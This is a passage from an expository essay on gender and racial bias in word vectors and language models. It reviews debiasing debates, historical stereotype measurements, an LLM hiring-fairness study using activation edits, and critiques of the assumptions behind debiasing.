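Arvind Narayanan, one of the three researchers, put the proposal more simply in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that mitigating prejudice should be a separate component of an AI system. MIT Technology Review (2016) later quoted him as saying that people should think of the biases "not as a bug but a feature", since a terrible prejudice in one application may be the information needed in another.

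Joanna Bryson, another of the three, gave an example of such a component in *FAQ for our Semantics paper* (2017). She imagined a program about to write that the typical programmer likes to tie "his" tie in a knot. An explicit rule that people could inspect would change "his" to "their". The example also shows that such a rule may achieve little, because the sentence still has the programmer wearing a tie.

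Bryson also had a political objection. In *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?* (2016), she asked whether technology companies should set new norms for language, as newspaper editors and the Académie française have done. She preferred to measure bias and let people decide to change. She thought debiased systems would change the culture without people noticing.

### What survived in *Science*

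The published version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, is more cautious than the draft. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan dropped "necessarily" from the title and wrote that "text corpora", rather than "language itself", contain the imprints of historic biases. After the journal's review, Bryson thought they were all "slightly mortified by bits of" the draft.

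Bryson and Narayanan kept their main recommendation from 2017, which Bryson's slides *There Is No AI Ethics* describe as designing systems that compensate for prejudice before they act. She objects that debiasing assumes people can list all the biases and agree on what fairness requires. Narayanan said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that biases should be treated as part of the language, with an explicit way of deciding which are acceptable. Bryson (2017) still held that meaning is "no more or less than how a word is used".

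### Whether removal damages meaning

The draft's boldest claim is that bias is identical to meaning, and Narayanan concludes from this in his post that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". Hal Daumé III objected in a comment on the post that "doctor" may correlate with "male", but he would not call maleness part of the word's meaning. Bryson conceded that saying all bias is meaning may go too far, but she defended the underlying idea that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use.

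Removing an association changes meaning under that definition, but the definition doesn't measure how much harm this does. Hard debiasing barely affected results on the standard similarity and analogy tests in 2016. The nonlinear methods reduced performance considerably more. The harm therefore depends on how much one removes and what the vectors are used for.

In another comment on CITP's post, Harald Korneliussen points to a weakness in equating use with meaning. A text that attacks the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in the vectors, since the words still occur together.

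The historian Ben Schmidt, who had tried removing gender from vectors in 2015, answered the draft within days. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), he pointed out that word vectors are a compressed table of which words occur together, so they aren't proof of anything about meaning by themselves. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training also exaggerated the gender associations of stereotyped words such as "nurse" beyond what was in the text. This weakens the claim about perception, since debiasing partly removes associations that training added.

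The distinction between perception and action is also hard to apply to simple programs. A search engine that ranks pages by cosine similarity has no later stage that could apply a rule against using stereotypes. The word vectors directly determine the ranking, so somebody would have to build that stage first.

### The argument for a neutral default

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated the objection that word vectors merely reflect society, and that people should therefore debias society instead. They replied that computer systems increasingly depend on the vectors, and that less biased systems could help in a small way to make society less biased. At the very least, they argued, machine learning should not amplify the bias. They accepted that the original vectors could hold useful statistics for specific applications, but recommended erring "on the side of neutrality" and using debiased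 vectors as much as possible.

This argument depends on how people use the vectors. Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, said in KBIA's public radio report *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016) that people plug the vectors into larger programs as a black box, without deciding whether the biases should be there. The team warned in Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016) that wide adoption could greatly amplify stereotypes.

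According to KBIA, Kalai said the team was deliberately offering only a technique and no debiased vectors, because computer scientists should not choose which biases are good or bad. But the paper recommends "the debiased embeddings provided here", and anyone who downloads them gets the team's choice of which biases to remove.

Schmidt was more worried that the draft would give engineers an excuse not to act. He argued that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and that telling engineers to consult one before changing any vectors would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He also thought the draft might be saying only that people should debias vectors when they use them, not when they distribute them. He thought this might be right in principle, but that in most cases no one would do it.

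Schmidt's reading separates two choices that the debate tends to merge: whether to change the vectors or the program's output, and whether the publisher or the user should make the change. For example, a user who projects gender out of the vectors for one hiring program changes the vectors that program uses, but leaves the published ones intact for everyone else.

### Correcting the output

*The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022), a philosophical paper, defends controlling stereotypes at a model's output. It calls a model descriptively accurate if it reflects how people actually use language, and normatively correct if it reflects how people ought to use it. The paper compares debiasing to an imaginary camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable, so the police could not identify a robber from its photo of the robbery.

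How much correction makes sense depends on the application. Speech recognition allows none, because the program has to transcribe a sexist remark exactly as someone said it. Translation allows little more. Many true captions can describe the same image, and a captioning program should avoid the insulting ones. Dialogue systems allow the most correction, and they should never give a sexist remark as their own answer.

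Deery and Bailey's translation example shows how an output rule can fail. After Google began offering both "he" and "she" for single Turkish sentences, they translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse". The rule covered sentences without context, but in a longer text the stereotype still overrode the context.

They illustrate control at the output with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, so that the panel can't see their gender. But the screen limits what the panel perceives, not how it judges the playing. It is a good example of fairness through blindness, which works here because the panel needs only the sound.

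Deery and Bailey think correcting a model's output still leaves some conflicts. In 2018, women headed 5 percent of the 500 largest US companies. If an image search for "CEO" reflected that figure, changing the results to show more women would avoid reinforcing the stereotype but hide evidence of a disparity that someone might want to redress. Leaving the results alone would keep the evidence but risk amplifying the bias, because repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, and what they then write can become training text for the next model.

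This dilemma arises only if the output is biased because it is accurate. Deery and Bailey doubt that real search results are accurate enough for it to arise. If the bias comes from poor sampling of the text, correcting it does not reduce accuracy. Removing the part of a word's lean that training has exaggerated should not reduce accuracy either, but no current method removes that part alone.

### A century of stereotypes

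The strongest case for leaving vectors alone comes from research that uses them to study stereotypes. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained them on Google Books and a historical collection of American English. To measure a word's lean, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of men's words into m and those of women's words into f, and computed

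lean(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

A positive value means that w is closer to the women's words. They averaged this over lists of occupations or adjectives.

They first checked the measure against census data. With p for the share of women in an occupation, they used log[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 when women and men are equally common. In Google's news vectors, this value accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the occupations' lean, and occupations with equal numbers of women and men had almost no lean. The relationship was similar in each decade, so a lean of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation with about 12 percent women whether the text came from early or late in the century. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean of occupations moved steadily towards zero as more women entered them.

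But the vectors followed stereotypes more closely than employment. When Garg and colleagues predicted how far an occupation's vector leaned toward one gender from both its share of women and the 2016 crowd workers' stereotype ratings, the ratings were significant (p < 0.00001) and the share of women was not (p > 0.2). This matters for the claim that some tasks need the facts in the vectors, because if a program used the vectors to estimate who did a job, its estimate would partly reflect what people believed about the job.

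Adjectives show attitudes that censuses don't record. Garg and colleagues compared the gender associations of 230 adjectives with ratings people gave in 1977 and 1990, and found significant agreement for both periods. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no significant change. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920, but was outside the top 100 by 1990. The adjectives' gender associations also changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between other consecutive decades.

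For ethnicity, Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames per group. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. The pattern shifted in the 1960s, when a new law increased Asian immigration, and again in the 1980s. Associations with Russian surnames shifted in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, while those with Hispanic surnames changed gradually. They left out Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

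They also trained GloVe on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words for terrorism were closer to words for Islam than to words for Christianity, and the difference grew after the 1993 and 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center.

The ethnic results need more caution than the gender results. Asian surnames were probably rare in American books in 1910, and van Loon and colleagues found that rarity alone can bring a name closer to negative words. If the names became more common over the century, that could explain some of the decline in their association with words like "barbaric". Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word, and point out that books may not reflect popular attitudes.

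Hard debiasing would erase the gender results. It puts neutral words equally far from the men's and the women's words, so every lean would be zero and the graph of a century of change would be flat.

Other researchers depend on the associations in the same way. *Sexist textbooks* (2024) applies word2vec and simple counts to 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) runs WEAT on Wikipedia text in 82 languages and general web text in 75, and reports stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* tests the stereotype content model on 600 billion words of online text. The theory predicts that warmth and competence are unrelated or negatively correlated, but they were positively correlated across 20 social groups.

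### Who acts, and what they can see

Researchers like Garg and colleagues know the vectors contain stereotypes and want to keep them there to study. Relying on awareness works much less well for developers who have never heard of the problem. As Deery and Bailey point out, a published model can end up in many applications that its makers never learn about. A neutral default might protect the people those applications affect, but it could also lead developers to skip testing because they believe the problem is solved. That would be a mistake, because Gonen and Goldberg's experiments found that much of the gender bias can still be recovered from debiased vectors.

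Proxies defeat blindness because a program can penalize "softball" even after losing all access to "she". They can also defeat a correction at the output. In a hypothetical example, a program scores 100 equally qualified women and 100 equally qualified men. Fifty of the women mention softball and lose 10 points each, while no man mentions it. The average gap is 5 points, so the employer adds 5 points to every woman's score. The averages now match, but the women who mentioned softball are still 5 points too low and the other women are 5 points too high. To correct each woman's score, the employer would have to find the proxy.

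A rule about a program's output also has to correct the bias in the right direction. Recent results on hiring show that assuming the program follows the familiar stereotype may make the bias worse.

### Instructions and removal in hiring

In 2016 no common program could accept an instruction to ignore gender. Language models can, so they allow a rough test of whether a system can keep its associations but obey a rule against acting on them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared such instructions with removing race and gender directions inside the models.

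Researchers asked models to decide whether to interview applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a race and a gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple setting, the instructions kept racial and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero.

The instructions failed once Karvonen and Marks added realistic details such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points. Asking these three to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned with an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (For that test, the older Claude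 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. An employer who expected bias against women and gave them extra points would have widened the gender gap. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps about the same.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason.

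Their removal method works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. It has these steps:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, divide each number in it by that number's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
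3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Because u has length 1, v′ · u = b for every applicant. If the groups' averages along u are 0.4 and −0.2, b is their midpoint, 0.1. Setting b = 0 gives the same projection as in hard debiasing, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint.

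They tried this on four models whose internals are public. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also worked when college ties served as a proxy for race. When no names were given, the models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. Directions learned from the artificial examples greatly reduced this gap too. A college indicates more than race, but a race direction removed most of the effect, which suggests that race was a large part of it.

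The cost varied. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

This is good evidence against relying on instructions alone, at least for these 2025 models, but weaker evidence against the awareness position as a whole. The instructions stayed in the prompt, so the study compared instructions alone with instructions plus removal. Karvonen and Marks did not test a separate component that checks or adjusts the decisions. They also didn't measure who deserved an interview, so equal rates don't show that the models chose well. The prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions, and the tests compared only Black applicants with white applicants and women with men.

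The removal also meets one of the awareness position's main demands, that remedies suit the application, because it happens while the model screens applicants and anyone can switch it off for another task. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the model's concepts of them.

### Three choices

Historians who want to know how writers described nurses in 1920 and 1980 should keep the original vectors, because debiasing would remove the associations they want to study. Their main task is to check the measurement, including whether training exaggerated the change. A debiased copy can also be useful alongside the original. Schmidt used a gender-neutral version to find gendered synonyms, which are words with similar meanings that people apply to different genders, one to women and the other to men.

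The associations have no legitimate use in a résumé ranker, so the employer should remove them for this program. If the ranker uses fixed vectors, deleting gendered words from the text or using strong debiasing is a better start than hard debiasing, which widened the gender gap in Prost and colleagues' test on biographies. If it uses a language model, the employer can edit the activations only when the model's internals are open. The hiring study gives little reason to trust an instruction instead when the model is closed.

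The employer then needs to test the ranker with the real job description and company details, and with résumés that differ only in a college or a hobby. The auditors need records of applicants' gender and ethnicity to do this, but the ranker should never receive those records and can be kept as blind to both traits as possible. If a gap remains, the auditors should look for the proxy or the biased training decisions behind it before adjusting anyone's score.

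**Vectors published for anyone** are the hardest case, because the publisher can't know how they will be used. Luminoso, which builds text-analysis products on pre-trained vectors, warns that such a system may default to treating a surgeon as a man. Luminoso's customers are unlikely to look at the vectors, so they wouldn't see a notice in the download folder.

That favours a neutral default, but only if debiased vectors reliably make programs fairer. Hard debiasing helped in Zhao and colleagues' coreference program but not in the biographies, so a publisher can't promise that the debiased file is safer.

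A user with the original vectors can subtract the gender component from each one in a single pass, but a user with only the debiased file can't restore it. If the first number is the gender component, (0.3, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.5) both become (0, 0.5), and a user can't tell from the file which was which.

The publisher should therefore offer both files under descriptive names, along with test results for a few common uses and the list of words that kept their gender. If there can be only one file, it should be the original. This choice harms people affected by programs whose developers never read the documentation, but the publisher can reduce that harm by including the code for removing stereotypes.

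## Questioning the assumptions behind debiasing

Anyone who debiases word vectors first has to decide what gender is, which words should have a gender, whom a stereotype harms and what an unbiased vector would look like. Critics dispute the usual answer to each of these questions. Most of their objections are at least partly right, but they are stronger arguments against calling the debiased vectors neutral than against debiasing them.

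### Gender as a line with two ends

Hard debiasing places every word somewhere on a line between "he" and "she". A year earlier, in *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) had trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors and projected two gender directions, "he" minus "she" and "man" minus "woman", out of every vector.

Removing the gender component changed the neighbours of "she" a great deal. "Ditzy" and "bubbly" dropped out of the top 20, and "guy" rose from 1,826th place to about sixth. "Professor" replaced "teacher", and Schmidt attributes this to students using the grander title more often for men. The closest word to "bossy" had been "pushy", but after the change "arrogant" and "cocky" were close too.

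(The removal was not quite complete. Suppose the two differences have a cosine of 0.5 and a word leans 0.3 along each. Removing the first leaves a lean of 0.15 along the second, and removing that puts back a lean of −0.075 along the first.)

Schmidt then looked for male-leaning and female-leaning words that were each other's closest match once gender was removed. He found 377 such pairs, including "genius" with "goddess" and "philosophy" with "sociology". He worried that pairing words makes gender look like a zero-sum game, so he also looked for words with no real counterpart. "Unbalanced", "invasive" and "unsafe" leaned female, and the nearest male-leaning word to each was "inappropriate", although gender explained little of the difference. He concluded that students have a richer vocabulary for calling women unprofessional. None of the three female-leaning words appears in the table printed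 with that claim, so the analysis is worth rerunning before anyone relies on it.

Schmidt says his procedure does not reject the gender binary as most people mean it. The procedure has to assume a line between male and female in order to remove it, and he wanted to understand how gender works in language, not to change it. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe his work as a simpler proposal for debiasing, which fits his calculation better than his aim.

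A more far-reaching critique comes from queer studies, which examines how paired categories such as "heterosexual" and "homosexual" look symmetrical although one serves as the norm, and how they leave out anyone who fits neither. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) finds the same thinking behind WEAT and hard debiasing, in the form of two myths.

Calado rejects the assumption that bias is categorical and that a single score can therefore capture it. Such a score lumps together stereotypes, underrepresentation and degrading language, which need different remedies. An association between women and "delicate" may refer to subtlety or to weakness, and it does harm when people use it to demean women or justify controlling them. However, "categorical" is a poor description of WEAT, which produces a graded effect size, and Caliskan and colleagues distinguish bias from its harmful forms in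 the passage Calado quotes. But Calado is right that the size of an association does not show whether it hurts anyone.

The other mistaken assumption is that gendered words are mirror images, so that balancing them produces equality. "Spinster" is an insult, but "bachelor" is not. Suppose "spinster" has a component of 0.4 along a direction that represents contempt, at right angles to gender, and "bachelor" has a component of 0. The equalize step gives both words the midpoint, 0.2. This makes "spinster" half as insulting, but it also makes "bachelor" equally insulting.

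Calado would keep the binary but mix its two sides, for example by adding phrases like "the pretty doctor" to the training text. The paper cites earlier work on this idea but does not test it on word vectors. It also leaves nonbinary identities to future work, which is a large omission in a critique of binary thinking. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) address these identities in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, and warn that treating gender as binary can help erase nonbinary people. This criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Kai-Wei Chang worked on both the 2021 paper and hard debiasing, and Dev and Phillips had developed their own projection method.

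### What a third group would require

Representing a third gender, like a third religion, takes at least one more direction. If "she" is at (1, 0), "he" at (−1, 0), a word for a third gender at (0, 1) and an occupation at (0.3, −0.4), the occupation's dot products with the three words are 0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. Projecting out the line between "he" and "she" moves the occupation to (0, −0.4), which makes the first two dot products 0 but leaves the third at −0.4. Direct bias measures only the component along the removed line, so it would be zero even though the occupation is still further from the word for the third gender than from the other two.

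The differences among k groups can span k − 1 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their algorithm for sets of any size and any number of directions, with racial and religious bias in mind, so the subtraction itself works for more than two groups. But WEAT compares only two groups at a time, so comparing every pair takes three tests for three groups and 45 for ten.

Finding words to represent genders other than male and female is harder. "They" is the obvious pronoun to add to "she" and "he", but it is usually plural, so a direction computed from it would probably represent number more than gender. Newer pronouns such as "xe" are rare, and rare words have unreliable vectors. There may be no list of words for people who move between groups or belong to none.

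All ten pairs behind the single line consist of a female word and a male word, so the large first component shows only that the pairs differ in a similar way. It can't show that gender has two ends, because the analysis never included anything else. The best defence of the line, that it describes a pattern in text and not people, is fair but doesn't remove this limitation. A developer who wants a search engine to stop ranking John above Mary can still use the line, as long as nobody then describes the search engine as free of gender bias.

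### Words with a gender and words without

Hard debiasing also requires every word to be either gender-specific or gender-neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues had trouble classifying words such as "beard", "estrogen", "rabbi" and "nursing". They hesitated over "rabbi" because Reform Jewish congregations recognize women as rabbis. "Nursing" is neutral as the name of a profession, but they considered it specific to women when it means breastfeeding a baby.

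The method's list of exceptions includes neither "rabbi" nor "nursing", so the method removes the gender component from both. For "rabbi", this favors one side of a religious disagreement, because some congregations accept only men as rabbis. For "nursing", neither keeping nor removing the component is right, because a single vector has to represent both the profession and breastfeeding.

The list also ties anatomy to gender. "Womb", "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" keep their gender component, and all ten crowd workers accepted the two cancers as an appropriate female and male pair. That pairing suits most patients, but a transgender woman can have prostate cancer, and a program that used the vectors to match patients with medical information might fail to show her what she needs.

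Bolukbasi and colleagues had web search in mind, so when they were unsure whether a word was gender-neutral or gender-specific, they counted it as neutral. A medical program might treat the same words as gender-specific. The division between the two groups is therefore easier to defend as a design choice for one kind of program than as a fact about English.

The assumption that gender associations in word vectors reflect stereotypes fails in languages such as Spanish, where nearly every noun is masculine or feminine. "Luna" (moon) takes feminine articles and adjectives, and "sol" (sun) takes masculine ones. Because word vectors are learned from neighbouring words, the vector for "luna" has something in common with those for words for women, for grammatical reasons unrelated to any stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues left such languages to future work.

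One remedy for fixed vectors, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, is to estimate a grammatical direction m separately from the direction d between women's and men's words, then subtract the overlap. If both have length 1, the corrected direction is

d′ = d − (d · m)m

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended the idea to the context-dependent vectors of language models. They collected nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine. They placed each noun in ten plain sentences that were nearly the same for every noun, so that the topic would not influence the result. They also tried Wikipedia sentences, giving less weight to nouns that seemed to have picked up social associations.

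To score a direction, they removed it and checked how much grammatical gender remained in the inanimate nouns and whether 100 pairs of occupation words, such as "actor" and "actriz", were still distinct. The plain sentences worked best, without weighting. The difference between the average masculine and average feminine noun did better than directions from trained classifiers, much as mean projection had done in English.

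Grammar and meaning can be separated to some extent, but the boundary between them is in doubt. Xiao and Li say that Spanish writers often associate the moon with softness and the sun with strength, and they treat these associations as contamination. Psychologists disagree about whether grammatical gender influences how people think of objects. If it does, the moon's association with softness comes partly from grammar. Plain sentences can't settle this, because a trained model uses what it has learned about "luna" in every sentence where the word appears. The scores also reward keeping "actor" and "actriz" apart, which doesn't measure stereotypes about actors.

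### Whom a bias harms

Debiasing papers usually assume that a bias harms someone. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined how 146 papers on bias in language software justified their work. The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with word vectors or similar representations. Blodgett and colleagues sorted the 146 papers' stated motivations and techniques by type of harm. Allocational harm means an unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit. Representational harm means portraying a group badly or ignoring it.

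| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlation with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

(Some papers fall into several rows, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks.)

The first row matters most for debiasing. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16 percent of the papers cited both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, typically unfair résumé filtering, as reasons for concern. The papers often did not measure the more distant harm. One example they give is the warning by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the vectors risk introducing bias into real-world systems.

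That criticism is slightly harsh, because the 2016 paper does describe a particular harm in its example of a search for a doctoral student. But none of the paper's tests measures where Mary's page appears in the results.

The word "bias" also obscures who is harmed. Blodgett and colleagues point out that researchers use "racial bias" both when African American names lie closer to unpleasant words and when a filter rates tweets in African American English as more offensive. The name associations concern people whom others write about, while the filter affects writers, who may have their posts removed or have to change how they write. Changing the vectors for names would do little to help these writers.

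Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also want researchers to work with the people affected and to treat stereotyping as a harm in itself, so that researchers don't have to imagine a consequence such as a lost job to show why it matters.

Few papers seem to have followed this advice. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 (82 percent) gave no working definition of bias. Of those 155, 94 appeared in the last five years, after the 2020 survey. Gender was a subject of 151 papers, and only 20 explained how to apply their findings in real systems.

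The figure of 94 does not show that the habit got worse, because the number of papers on AI bias also rose sharply. Ghosh and Wilson also set a demanding standard. They do not accept a purely mathematical definition, so a formula like the one for direct bias would not meet it. This is reasonable if the question is whom the bias harms, since the formula doesn't identify those people.

A smaller review is more encouraging than its conclusions suggest. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, looked at 20 papers from 2025 and concluded that the field fails to define bias or identify the people it affects. Yet the review's own summaries credit most of the papers with some definition, and many with naming the people affected. (The selection stopped once there were enough papers for the analysis, so it isn't a representative sample.)

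In one of the 20, Rao and colleagues had language models score interview transcripts from Indian and British job applicants. Changing the names alone made no difference, but the models gave the Indian applicants lower scores because of how they spoke. Anyone who had defined the harm as prejudice against names would have missed this.

### A neutral meaning to restore

The word "debiasing" suggests that removing a stereotype leaves an unbiased meaning. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, argue that a meaning can be unbiased only relative to somebody's norms. They use the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias as a systematic departure from a norm. On that account, people who apply different norms will disagree about what is biased.

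Rudolph and colleagues propose seeing debiasing as conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. Astronomers did this when they adopted a concept of a planet that excludes Pluto. The work has three steps: finding out what the present concept is, deciding what it should be, and trying to get people to use the new one. Rudolph and colleagues mainly discuss language models, and treat word vectors as forerunners of these models.

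Debiasing methods target the typical picture that goes with a word more than the word's definition. A man can be a nurse, but in the United States, where about 85 percent of nurses were women in 2017, the typical nurse is a woman. If a model links "nurse" with women 95 percent of the time, the association is inaccurate, and accuracy alone is a reason to reduce it to 85 percent. An 85 percent association would be accurate, but it depends on social conditions that could change, and a designer might still want to weaken it.

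Some generalizations are true and stable but still unfair to act on. Women are shorter than men on average, yet it would be wrong to leave a woman off a basketball team for that reason without watching her play.

Hard debiasing goes past the 85 percent to something closer to an even split. We can't tell from the vectors which target to choose.

Debiasing raises the question of who decides what to change. Rudolph and colleagues note that every current method depends on choices made for the case at hand, including which groups to protect. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers also depends on such choices, since someone has to write the rules for the raters. Few institutions can afford to train the best models, so a few developers could end up revising concepts for everyone. Bryson raised a similar worry about technology companies in 2016.

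For fixed vectors, a narrow group of people made the choices. Five researchers picked the gender-specific words by hand, and crowd workers in the United States judged the stereotypes. But the researchers published their list, so anyone who disagrees with how it treats "rabbi" can edit it and repeat the subtraction on an ordinary computer, which users of a commercial language model cannot do.

The proposal is more convincing as a description of what debiasing involves than as a way to change how people think. Rudolph and colleagues accept that changing a model's output doesn't automatically change anyone's concepts, and they rely on an analogy with research on the media. The case is even weaker for word vectors, because most people never see them.

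### A change with a stated purpose

None of these objections rules out a limited change that its makers describe openly. In the search for a doctoral student, the developers could say that replacing "John" with "Mary" on a page should not move it in the results. To make that claim open to challenge, they would need to publish:

- the harm and the people it affects, here women whom employers or colleagues can't find
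- the groups and words covered, with the doubtful cases and the groups left out
- the target, such as equal ranking, and why they chose it over matching the actual workforce
- who made these choices, and how someone affected can object
- the test, which is to swap the names and compare the rankings

People can accept this change without believing that gender has two ends or that "nurse" has a neutral meaning. They can also check whether it worked. Bolukbasi and colleagues did part of this when they published their list and its doubtful cases. But they also advised using the resulting vectors by default, even in programs for which nobody had reconsidered the list.

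Publishing the details of a system's debiasing does not settle whether the system should exist. For example, it does not answer applicants who don't want a machine to rank them at all. Blodgett and colleagues object that technical repairs usually take the system for granted and leave the decisions with technologists.
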